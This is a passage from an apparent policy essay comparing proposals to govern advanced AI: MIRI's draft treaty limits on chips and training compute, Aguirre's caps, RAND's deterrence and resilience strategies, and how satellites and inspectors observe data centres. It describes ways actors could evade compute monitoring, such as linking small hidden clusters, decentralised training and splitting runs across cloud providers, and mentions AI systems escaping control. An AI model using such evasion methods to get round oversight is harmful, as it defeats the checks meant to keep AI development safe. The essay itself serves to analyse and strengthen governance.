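Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could easily train a model that requires approval without getting it. Training a prohibited model would take them a very long time, whereas someone with 100,000 such chips could do it in an afternoon.

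For sixteen chips, Scher and colleagues give times about half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers on which the figure of 10¹⁵ is based. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who trained this way would reach the legal threshold in the shorter time.

Cheats could try to combine many small clusters. If a government hid a hundred groups of sixteen chips and linked them without losing speed, the 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The draft treats linked groups as a single cluster and prohibits research into training methods that work across scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone trying to evade a ban to attempt this kind of distributed training, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data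 centres.

The limit of sixteen H100s is a compromise. Very few private individuals own that many, so it would hardly affect hobbyists. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can find 10,000 chips much more easily than 100, but it would allow more secret training. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen. For the smallest clusters, the limit would therefore rely partly on fear of informers and partly on how long a large training run would take.

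### How low should the training limit be?

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is very small by the standards of AI companies. MIRI estimates that one costs around a million dollars, and it does not think the much larger models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. A reader could reasonably ask why a treaty should forbid training runs that developers have already done dozens of times without disaster.

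MIRI answers that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. If algorithms and data stay fixed, researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors at predicting text will fall as they increase its training FLOP, but they can't predict which abilities will appear. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time developers will get more from the same FLOP. It admits that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still be a gamble.

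*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets the limit a thousand times higher. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote. He would also cap an AI system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap, which the MIRI draft lacks, would restrain a system that was dangerous because it could think very fast or run as many cooperating copies.

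Aguirre sets his caps high because he wants them only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He would control less extreme systems through safety regulation and strict legal liability for developers. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from advancing at all until researchers can make it safe.

The two plans also count training computation differently. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the computation used to produce its training data. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. The MIRI draft defines a training run as the process that adjusts a model's own parameters, so the large model's computation would apparently not count. Inspectors could examine the data for runs above 10²² FLOP, but a developer might still transfer much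 of a large model's ability to a small one whose training stayed below the threshold.

Aguirre hopes to avoid most physical inspection. Each AI chip would contain a secret key and would work only with a valid licence, which would cover a fixed amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the chip would need permission from a "governor", which could be the manufacturer, an international agency or several parties acting together. Phones already use similar hardware to lock themselves after a theft. He would apply the strictest version to clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues like the idea but doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government. They expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop, and would start with inspectors in data centres.

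*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent extinction by AI for at least 20 years. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan, with all frontier AI development passing through one international body. He endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will than his. His plan, like MIRI's, does not cap the total number of chips a country can have. These proposals mostly restrict what people do with large numbers of chips, so the phrase "caps on AI chips" describes them only loosely.

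### The costs the authors admit

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their proposed agreement. The world would go without some useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak commercial or military secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer.

The financial cost has grown since they wrote. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, estimated that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or 2% of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centres was approaching $1 trillion. Under the agreement, the chips could still run existing models, so the investment would keep some of its value, but companies are making much of it in the expectation of better models.

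They also accept that a government could abuse the powers they propose, since it would know where the chips were, see what developers trained and keep track of AI researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence is the greater danger to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who doubts that will think the new surveillance powers guard against a remote possibility.

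Every drawback of the halt grows with its length. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades, since nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They reject the hope that AI could quickly do the safety research itself, arguing that early systems might not be good enough at it and that people might not be able to trust the ones that were.

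### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Algorithmic progress is the most serious technical objection to any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the legal limit would be worth more every year:

value of the limit after t years, in today's FLOP = 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

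After two years, a legal training run could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. After a little over four years, it could match one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. MIRI says more recent data suggest much faster progress.

Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, but concedes that this may not work for long. The MIRI draft also allows lower thresholds, and would have the agency test lawfully trained models to learn how capable a model a given number of FLOP can now produce. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single H100 within about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual machines, and eventually for ordinary home computers.

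Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop algorithmic progress itself by restricting research. Their draft would forbid people to conduct, fund, teach or publish such research. They call these restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because a limit on chips alone would let developers keep advancing AI through better algorithms. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

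Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are enforceable because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. These measures would probably expose a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that they might miss a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary hardware.

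A sudden discovery would be harder to handle than steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Another such step could make the thresholds unsafe before the agency noticed. A different kind of AI that needed few chips would defeat the agreement, and the proposal doesn't claim otherwise.

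Another weakness is that the draft lets people use existing models freely, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Developers have since released far more capable models, and some of the gains come from giving a model more computing time after training, which a cap on training does not limit. An agreement signed today would probably need to limit how people use the best existing models for AI research, and inspectors would have to distinguish that research from the other work those models do on the same chips.

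## The case for renouncing sabotage and building resilience

Threats of sabotage and limits on chips both depend on outsiders being able to reach data centres, either to disable or inspect them. Michael Mazarr, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND would rather have the United States make its AI industry hard to attack and prepare for the harm that advanced AI may do as it develops. They fear that attacks on data centres could start a larger conflict, but they do not propose capping chips to prevent this.

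### The premise of gradual arrival

MAIM makes most sense if one project could suddenly leave every rival helpless. In his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a great many small steps, probably over a longer period than some have forecast. If he is right, no government will face a single moment when a rival is about to gain absolute dominance, so governments will have much less reason to strike.

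He also expects progress to be uneven. A country might be far ahead in one field and have no lead in another, and he doubts that greater intelligence will bring proportionate gains in biology or strategic decision-making, where causes interact and chance matters a lot. Even where AI brings large gains, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. James Fearon makes a similar point about weapons in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A military idea has to go through engineering, production and training before it can be used. This argument is good for tanks and missile defences but weaker for cyberattacks, because a state can copy a software weapon as soon as it works.

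Mazarr's last reason is that superintelligence will probably require approaches beyond today's language models, and that this variety will make progress even more uneven. But a new approach could instead produce a sudden jump, as the transformer did on a smaller scale.

A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for arriving first. Mazarr sees little sign of such beliefs so far. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that China might be content to let American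 companies reach AGI first and then copy their work. If so, sabotaging those companies would be counterproductive for China.

These beliefs could change quickly, so Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is nervous. He concedes that the US government has much less influence on this discussion than companies do, and companies have a strong incentive to impress investors.

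### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. In its first part, restraint and reassurance, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make this official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two governments could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that the governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the pledges as a base for further agreements.

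The second part is better intelligence about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. Agencies would watch for misuse and for systems that had escaped control, and try to trace attacks to whoever carried them out. Mazarr thinks this work will eventually matter more than reporting on rival armed forces. However, it overlaps heavily with the espionage on the bottom rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. A government that found foreign spies in its data centres could not easily tell whether they were there to observe or to prepare an attack.

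Third, Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in developing and applying AI so that it never falls decisively behind and feels desperate. The same reasoning applies to China, so both countries would keep advancing. Resilient Equilibrium would make the competition less violent but not necessarily slower.

Mazarr puts most weight on the fourth part, resilience. One aim is to prevent a surprise attack from crippling the American AI industry. The government and companies could disperse and conceal some facilities, defend and harden others, and keep spare capacity. The other aim is to protect wider society through measures such as stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and training people to keep essential services going when their usual systems fail. He also includes work on aligning and controlling AI under resilience.

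He favours this broader programme because he thinks the most likely dangers are a series of separate emergencies, such as a lethal pathogen designed with AI or a model that causes unintended harm. Destroying a Chinese data centre would not stop a terrorist who already had a capable model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise about an AI-driven cyber crisis reached a similar view. Their priorities included strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing a detailed response plan in advance. The exercise shows which preparations the participants wished they had made, but it cannot show how well those preparations would have worked.

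Under Mazarr's plan, each country would keep the ability to retaliate, in a variety of ways, against a rival that attacks, but would not punish a rival for building advanced AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because peace in the Cold War came from making a first strike futile, while MAIM would make first strikes part of the system.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack when it absorbs the attack before responding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply such Cold War ideas to the arrival of AGI. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. Without these countermeasures, a rival with a temporary advantage might be tempted to use it.

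They write that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and keeping its long-term options open. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it, and they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. This makes their advice easier for Washington to accept than a treaty that halts AI development, but it leaves companies free to build systems that nobody can control.

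*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online review, gives a fuller account of the strategy. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller object that a sprint to AGI relies on several assumptions at once:

- The United States will get there first.
- The benefits will come quickly.
- Rivals will not attack in the meantime.
- The winner's advantage will last.
- Society will cope with the disruption.

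If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the benefits may spread slowly enough for countries close behind to catch up. They propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to give early warning. They describe the strategy as relatively cheap.

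The reviewer doubts that the plan would cost little, since it includes duplicate facilities, hardening and two new bureaucracies. The reviewer also sees a tension in the plan, because Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that spies can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet they expect a new agency to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. A reasonable answer is that a weapon usually needs trials, equipment and trained users, so it may be easier to notice than an advance inside a model, though this is less convincing for cyberweapons.

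In a September 2025 chapter, Mueller described the problems of protection. Most defences require governments and companies to accept higher construction costs and slower work in advance. They must protect many targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power lines and researchers, and an attacker can choose whichever is left exposed. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may refuse to give up efficiency for security.

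Mueller also explains why defence alone may fail to deter. If an attack costs very little, a rival has little reason not to try it, even with a poor chance of success. A simplified condition for when an attack looks worthwhile is

p × B > K + r × L

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the value of success, K is the cost of attacking, r is the chance of being identified and punished, and L is the loss from punishment. Suppose a cyberattack costs a thousandth of what success is worth. Cutting its chance of success from 50% to 5% still leaves an expected gain fifty times the cost. If there is also a 10% chance of punishment as large as the hoped-for gain, the attack is no longer worthwhile. That punishment would not have been enough before the defences improved, so the two measures work better together.

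### How dispersal conflicts with both other plans

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave data centres exposed, while Mazarr wants to protect them. Both appeal to the Cold War. Mazarr compares an AI industry to a fleet of missile submarines, whose safety removes the temptation to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a superintelligence project to the nationwide missile defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Which comparison is better depends on what the project could do when finished. Protecting an industry that improves gradually is fairly harmless, but protecting a project that might soon disarm its rivals would alarm them.

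Dispersing chips makes both sabotage and inspection harder. Suppose a country owns a million H100s in ten data centres of 100,000 each. A rival could put all the chips out of use by disabling those ten sites. If the country spread the same chips evenly over a thousand sites, disabling ten would remove only 1% of them. Inspectors would have a hundred times as many sites to visit, and each would still hold enough chips to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. If inspectors had a 1% chance of overlooking any given site, they would have about a 90% chance of finding all ten large sites, but would miss about ten of the thousand small ones.

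The conflict is sharper for some protective measures than for others:

| Protective measure | Effect on threats of sabotage | Effect on an inspected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing chips among declared sites | An attacker has to disable more targets | Inspectors have more sites to check |
| Concealing chips | An attacker may not find them | Inspectors cannot trust the count |
| Hardening declared sites | Attacks are less likely to succeed | Inspection can continue, but enforcement by force is harder |
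| Keeping spare facilities | A project recovers sooner | A country that leaves the agreement can resume training sooner |
| Protecting hospitals and other public services | Attacks on AI projects harm fewer bystanders | Little or none |

Concealment is the hardest measure to reconcile with a treaty. A secret data centre would break the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, even if it were purely defensive. Hardening a declared site would not break the agreement, but it would weaken the threat of force behind the rules. A promise not to attack data centres fits well with a treaty as long as everyone complies, but the parties would need another way to deal with a country that expelled inspectors and started a forbidden training run.

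Dispersing the chips used in a large training run also usually slows the work. A company could spread out its customer services fairly easily while keeping its largest training clusters together. Those clusters would remain tempting targets, and MAIM may not require the whole industry to be vulnerable. However, Mueller notes that the American AI industry is so large, and has so many duplicate parts, that making it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be difficult even if Washington wanted to.

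He expects most protective measures to worry rivals less than new weapons would, because a hardened building gives its owner little power to attack. The reviewer of AGI Rideout objects that Beijing might see the same building as preparation for a bid to dominate AI. Transparency could help, but disclosing enough to reassure a rival would also help it choose targets.

### If a fast intelligence recursion is possible

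Mazarr acknowledges that the situation could change if there were a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. An intelligence recursion could be that threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but describes how much this would accelerate AI as less certain.

Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader begins a recursion that makes its research ten times faster. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. New factories and stronger power grids would probably come too late. The follower would have to decide within months whether to attack, and a pledge of restraint would be under the most strain during that time.

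The strongest reply for Mazarr's side is Fearon's argument that even a country with AGI could not safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect vital systems from computer networks. An attack that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. On this view, the follower could tolerate a large gap in AI because it could still inflict unbearable damage, so it would not need to risk war over a data centre.

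That protection might not last. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons would only buy a country time to build better means of retaliation, and that a country without a comparable AI industry would be too slow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also warn that very fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt. Continued investment might protect China or the United States from this, but it offers little to Russia, which has a large arsenal but little chance of keeping up in AI.

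Hendrycks and Khoja expect threatened states to act, so they would doubt that a pledge to renounce sabotage could survive a recursion. They write in AI Frontiers that even the leader's allies would be gravely concerned, because they too would suffer if the leader lost control of its AI. The threat of nuclear retaliation would not prevent that loss of control, and a well-protected data centre would be harder for outsiders to shut down. Mazarr can fairly respond that a fast recursion would not make sabotage easier or less likely to start a war. But he would then have to rely on safety work inside the country doing the research, which other governments could neither direct nor easily check.

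Supporters of negotiated limits can accept much of Mazarr's case against sabotage and still reject his remedy. They want to prevent the recursion so that no government has to choose between attacking and waiting. If progress is as gradual as he expects, they have more time to negotiate but will find it harder to persuade governments that a halt is worth the sacrifice. If progress is fast, they need the agreement in place beforehand, and widespread dispersal would make it harder to enforce.

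A conditional pledge might bring the camps closer. The United States and China could promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects unless one of them began an intelligence recursion. Most companies could then protect their ordinary services, while the largest training clusters stayed open to inspection. Both governments would need to agree on what counted as a recursion and be able to recognise one in time.

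## Whether rivals can observe each other's training runs

A government would have to know a lot about what happens in its rival's data centres to recognise a recursion in time. MAIM depends on such knowledge, because a state that threatens sabotage has to decide which project to attack and when. Barnett and Scher write that the standoff would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Outsiders can learn a lot about a country's data centre buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment, but much less about which models its companies are training and very little about how capable those models will be.

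### What an observer can see from outside

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of large AI data centres. Its analysts use news reports, company announcements and building permits to find likely sites, then buy satellite images of them. An AI data centre usually has large cooling units around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it and an electrical substation nearby, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have.

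The cooling units also reveal roughly how much power the computers can use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts divide the result by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need. They usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

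Epoch AI believes that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

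Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They left out one zone of nearly identical buildings because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Elsewhere they looked for signs that the machines were on, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone who bought the right images had about 20 months' warning.

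Even with this wide range, the campus could certainly break the MIRI draft's limit. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for that draft, the whole campus could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 4 to 15 hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap, would take 5 to 21 months, and a rival worried about a run of that size would want a much better estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its analysts concentrate on large, recent data centres, mostly American ones, so the missing sites are not necessarily hidden. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, because they also have informers, intercepted messages and better satellites.

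Satellite images are also useful for checking companies' claims. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The study concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operations, because a finished site changes little from month to month.

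### What stays inside the building

Observers often don't know who is using a data centre. AI companies rent many of their chips from cloud providers, and the details are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. If analysts can't be sure who uses a large American site, they will find it even harder to tell what a Chinese one is computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers, because the US government otherwise cannot know how China is using its chips.

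Site visits help a little. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) write in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that few people outside China have seen inside its largest data center campuses. The one they toured is cooled without central chillers, which could mislead an analyst counting chillers from above.

Hendrycks and colleagues would use espionage to fill the gap. They write that one undisclosed flaw in iPhones or Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A spy with that access could find out what a company was training and what its staff thought of the results.

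However, the staff may not know how capable the model will be. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft agreement, notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. They can also extend a model's abilities considerably after training it. A foreign agency that stole the developers' forecasts would therefore have only their guesses about what the model could do.

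### Weak proxies and the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) centres its criticism of MAIM on observation. It gives four reasons to expect the United States and China to misread each other: chips and data centres are weak proxies for progress, progress may be too fast for observers to follow, development goes on in many places at once, and spying may itself cause a crisis.

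Arnold's example of a weak proxy is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less and used much less infrastructure than American companies did for their leading models. Its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold concludes that agencies should also track talent, energy, new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, though these are much harder to photograph.

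Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 46 days on 2,000 H100s, again at 50% utilisation. A cluster of that size draws about two megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* finds satellite surveillance reliable only above about ten megawatts, so a government could have trained a model like R1 in a building that satellites would probably not distinguish from an ordinary one.

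R1 is nevertheless weaker evidence against MAIM than it first appears. It brought DeepSeek closer to the leading American companies but not far ahead of them. American officials had misjudged the size of that gap, and outsiders could examine the model as soon as it was released. An intelligence recursion would need far more chips than R1 did, so a rival would be more likely to notice it, though the rival might still underestimate its progress.

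### Progress that outruns the observers

A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts understood what had happened. Arnold's extreme case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence lasting minutes, hours or days. Spies could hardly gather evidence, convince their government and prepare an attack in that time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That may be true of the whole process, but a rival can respond only once its analysts notice the recursion. If the recursion takes six months and the analysts need four to be confident it is happening, their government has two months to issue warnings, try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and wait for a response.

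Arnold also worries that both governments would understand this. Each might attack first, fearing that the other was about to attack on a false suspicion. The comparison with vulnerable nuclear arsenals is imperfect, because destroying a rival's data centres would not destroy its ability to retaliate. But a government that expects to lose its own AI project anyway has less reason to wait for better information.

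### Many laboratories and scattered chips

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, many with several sites, and more laboratories in allied countries. Spying may be easier for China, because American companies have poor security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. But many Chinese companies release their models openly, which lets anyone test them. If one side can see much more than the other, the side that sees less has to choose between attacking on weak evidence and holding off in the hope that no attack is needed.

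Training can also be spread across several locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two forms. A large company can train one model across several of its own data centres, or many people can pool their computers over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would use more than 800 megawatts on average, so none would be hard to find, but an observer might not realise that all twelve were training one model. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training out this way, but the methods are improving. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presents a Google DeepMind system for training language models across distant data centres that works over slower connections and tolerates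 hardware faults better.

Training runs conducted over the internet are much smaller than the largest ordinary runs. Import AI (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what it took to train Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts their growth at around twentyfold a year. If the largest ordinary runs grew fivefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI doubts that it will close this decade, because the organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips.

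The MIRI draft's limit is much closer. Templar, the biggest active network that Epoch AI found, was running at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. Templar recruits its participants openly, but a government could use similar methods in secret on chips it already owned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the size that the companies must report. It suggests that outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. For the next few years, distributed training is a much bigger threat to a low treaty limit than to a rival's ability to notice the largest projects.

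### Spying that provokes

An intelligence agency that breaks into a laboratory to judge its progress can also steal its methods. The victim cannot tell which the agency intended, and Arnold expects the theft of secrets to add to the tension. Even during the Cold War, when the superpowers tacitly accepted some spying, failed missions nearly led to dangerous escalation.

The prospect of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its progress. Arnold imagines China spreading false information, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, to make its research look less advanced than it is. Tighter secrecy and more counterespionage would make each side's estimates of the other less accurate when accuracy mattered most. Companies that exaggerate their progress to attract investors can cause the opposite error, leading rivals to overestimate it.

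### False alarms and missed projects

Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond.

Even fairly accurate observers would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that an agency looks at 1,000 suspected projects, of which 2% are dangerous. It catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is true is

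(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

The figures are invented, but they show which improvements would help most:

| Change to the agency's methods | True alarms | False alarms | Dangerous projects missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Catches every dangerous project | 20 | 49 | 0 | 29% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of the rest, not 5% | 18 | 9.8 | 2 | 65% |
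| Requires a second, independent check of the same accuracy | 16.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 87% |

Ruling out harmless projects makes an alarm much more likely to be true, while looking harder for dangerous ones barely helps. Adding a second check works best, but it means missing nearly twice as many dangerous projects. The second check also has to be independent, because two agencies that both judge a site by its power and cooling will tend to make the same mistakes.

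In reality, far fewer than 1,000 projects could plausibly lead to superintelligence, and analysts would study each for a long time. But they would have to reassess the projects repeatedly. An agency that assessed 20 harmless projects every month and wrongly flagged 5% of them each time would still raise 12 false alarms a year.

A frightened government might act on such alarms anyway. If attacks work and there are 49 false alarms for every 18 true ones, attacking on every alarm will seem worthwhile to a government that considers missing a dangerous project more than about 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. A leader who believes that a rival's superintelligence would ruin their country will put that ratio far higher.

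### Inspection won by threats

Inspectors could provide the independent check, but Abecassis considers it circular to seek inspections by threatening sabotage. The threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has done what is forbidden, and the state wants inspectors because it can't tell.

He thinks the state could get around this problem by threatening AI projects that are not dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. He compares this to blackmail and thinks governments would have good reason to resist it. The rival might also show inspectors only what it wanted them to see, so the state would have to be very suspicious of anything it learned this way.

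The problem is not entirely circular, because outsiders have some information to start with. A state could threaten to act against any site above a certain power threshold if its rival refused to admit inspectors there. Satellites could identify most sites above that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage a gradual process of this kind. However, most large data centres do ordinary work, so the state would mainly be threatening harmless ones. Its rival could also reasonably suspect that the inspections were meant to produce a list of targets.

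Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Arnold objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and may not exist until research has passed the point at which they were needed.

### Whether a chip limit needs less to be seen

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answered Rehman and colleagues, by blaming the race rather than MAIM. They write that without measures to steady the race, a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models. This is a persuasive argument for MAIM over an unmanaged race, but it does not show that every alternative needs the same information.

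Under an agreed chip limit, nobody would have to judge how capable a model was. In Arnold's stockpile example, a government considering sabotage must know whether the chips are for a cloud service or a bid for superintelligence. An inspector enforcing the limit would only have to count the chips, because any above the limit would break the rule whatever their purpose.

The FAS study gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from planning a data centre to opening it. Observers watching for new buildings would also have much longer to investigate than those watching for a sudden advance in software, at least until a country broke the agreement using chips it already had.

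Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to find more sites than a rival trying to disable the leading project. The rival can ignore small clusters, whereas the MIRI draft covers any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* agrees only about large ones. In one test it cites, an image classifier found every data centre above ten megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly at the start.

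A limit on how chips are used is harder to verify than a limit on their number, because inspectors must find out what the chips are computing, as spies must under MAIM. But inspectors would be inside the building with the owner's consent, where they could measure power and network traffic and rerun samples of the declared work. If a reading looked suspicious, they could ask for an explanation or have the machines switched off. A foreign agency with the same suspicion under MAIM could only keep spying, issue a warning or attack.

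Under either kind of limit, a company with a much better algorithm could produce another surprise like DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the rules.

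## Where a red line could be drawn

A state that can see what a rival's laboratories are doing still has to decide which activity would justify sabotage, and say so early enough for the rival to avoid it. David Abecassis of MIRI used Mazarr's account of deterrence to draw up seven conditions for such a threat to work:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
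3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the rival's possible gain.
7. The rival's government responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is the red line, which has to be unavoidable, observable and clear. These requirements conflict. A line set at data centres above a certain size is clear, and satellites can monitor it, but a rival might find a way to build superintelligence in smaller ones. A line set at superintelligence itself is unavoidable, but by the time anyone could confirm that a rival had crossed it, the threat of sabotage would be useless.

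### An intelligence recursion as the line

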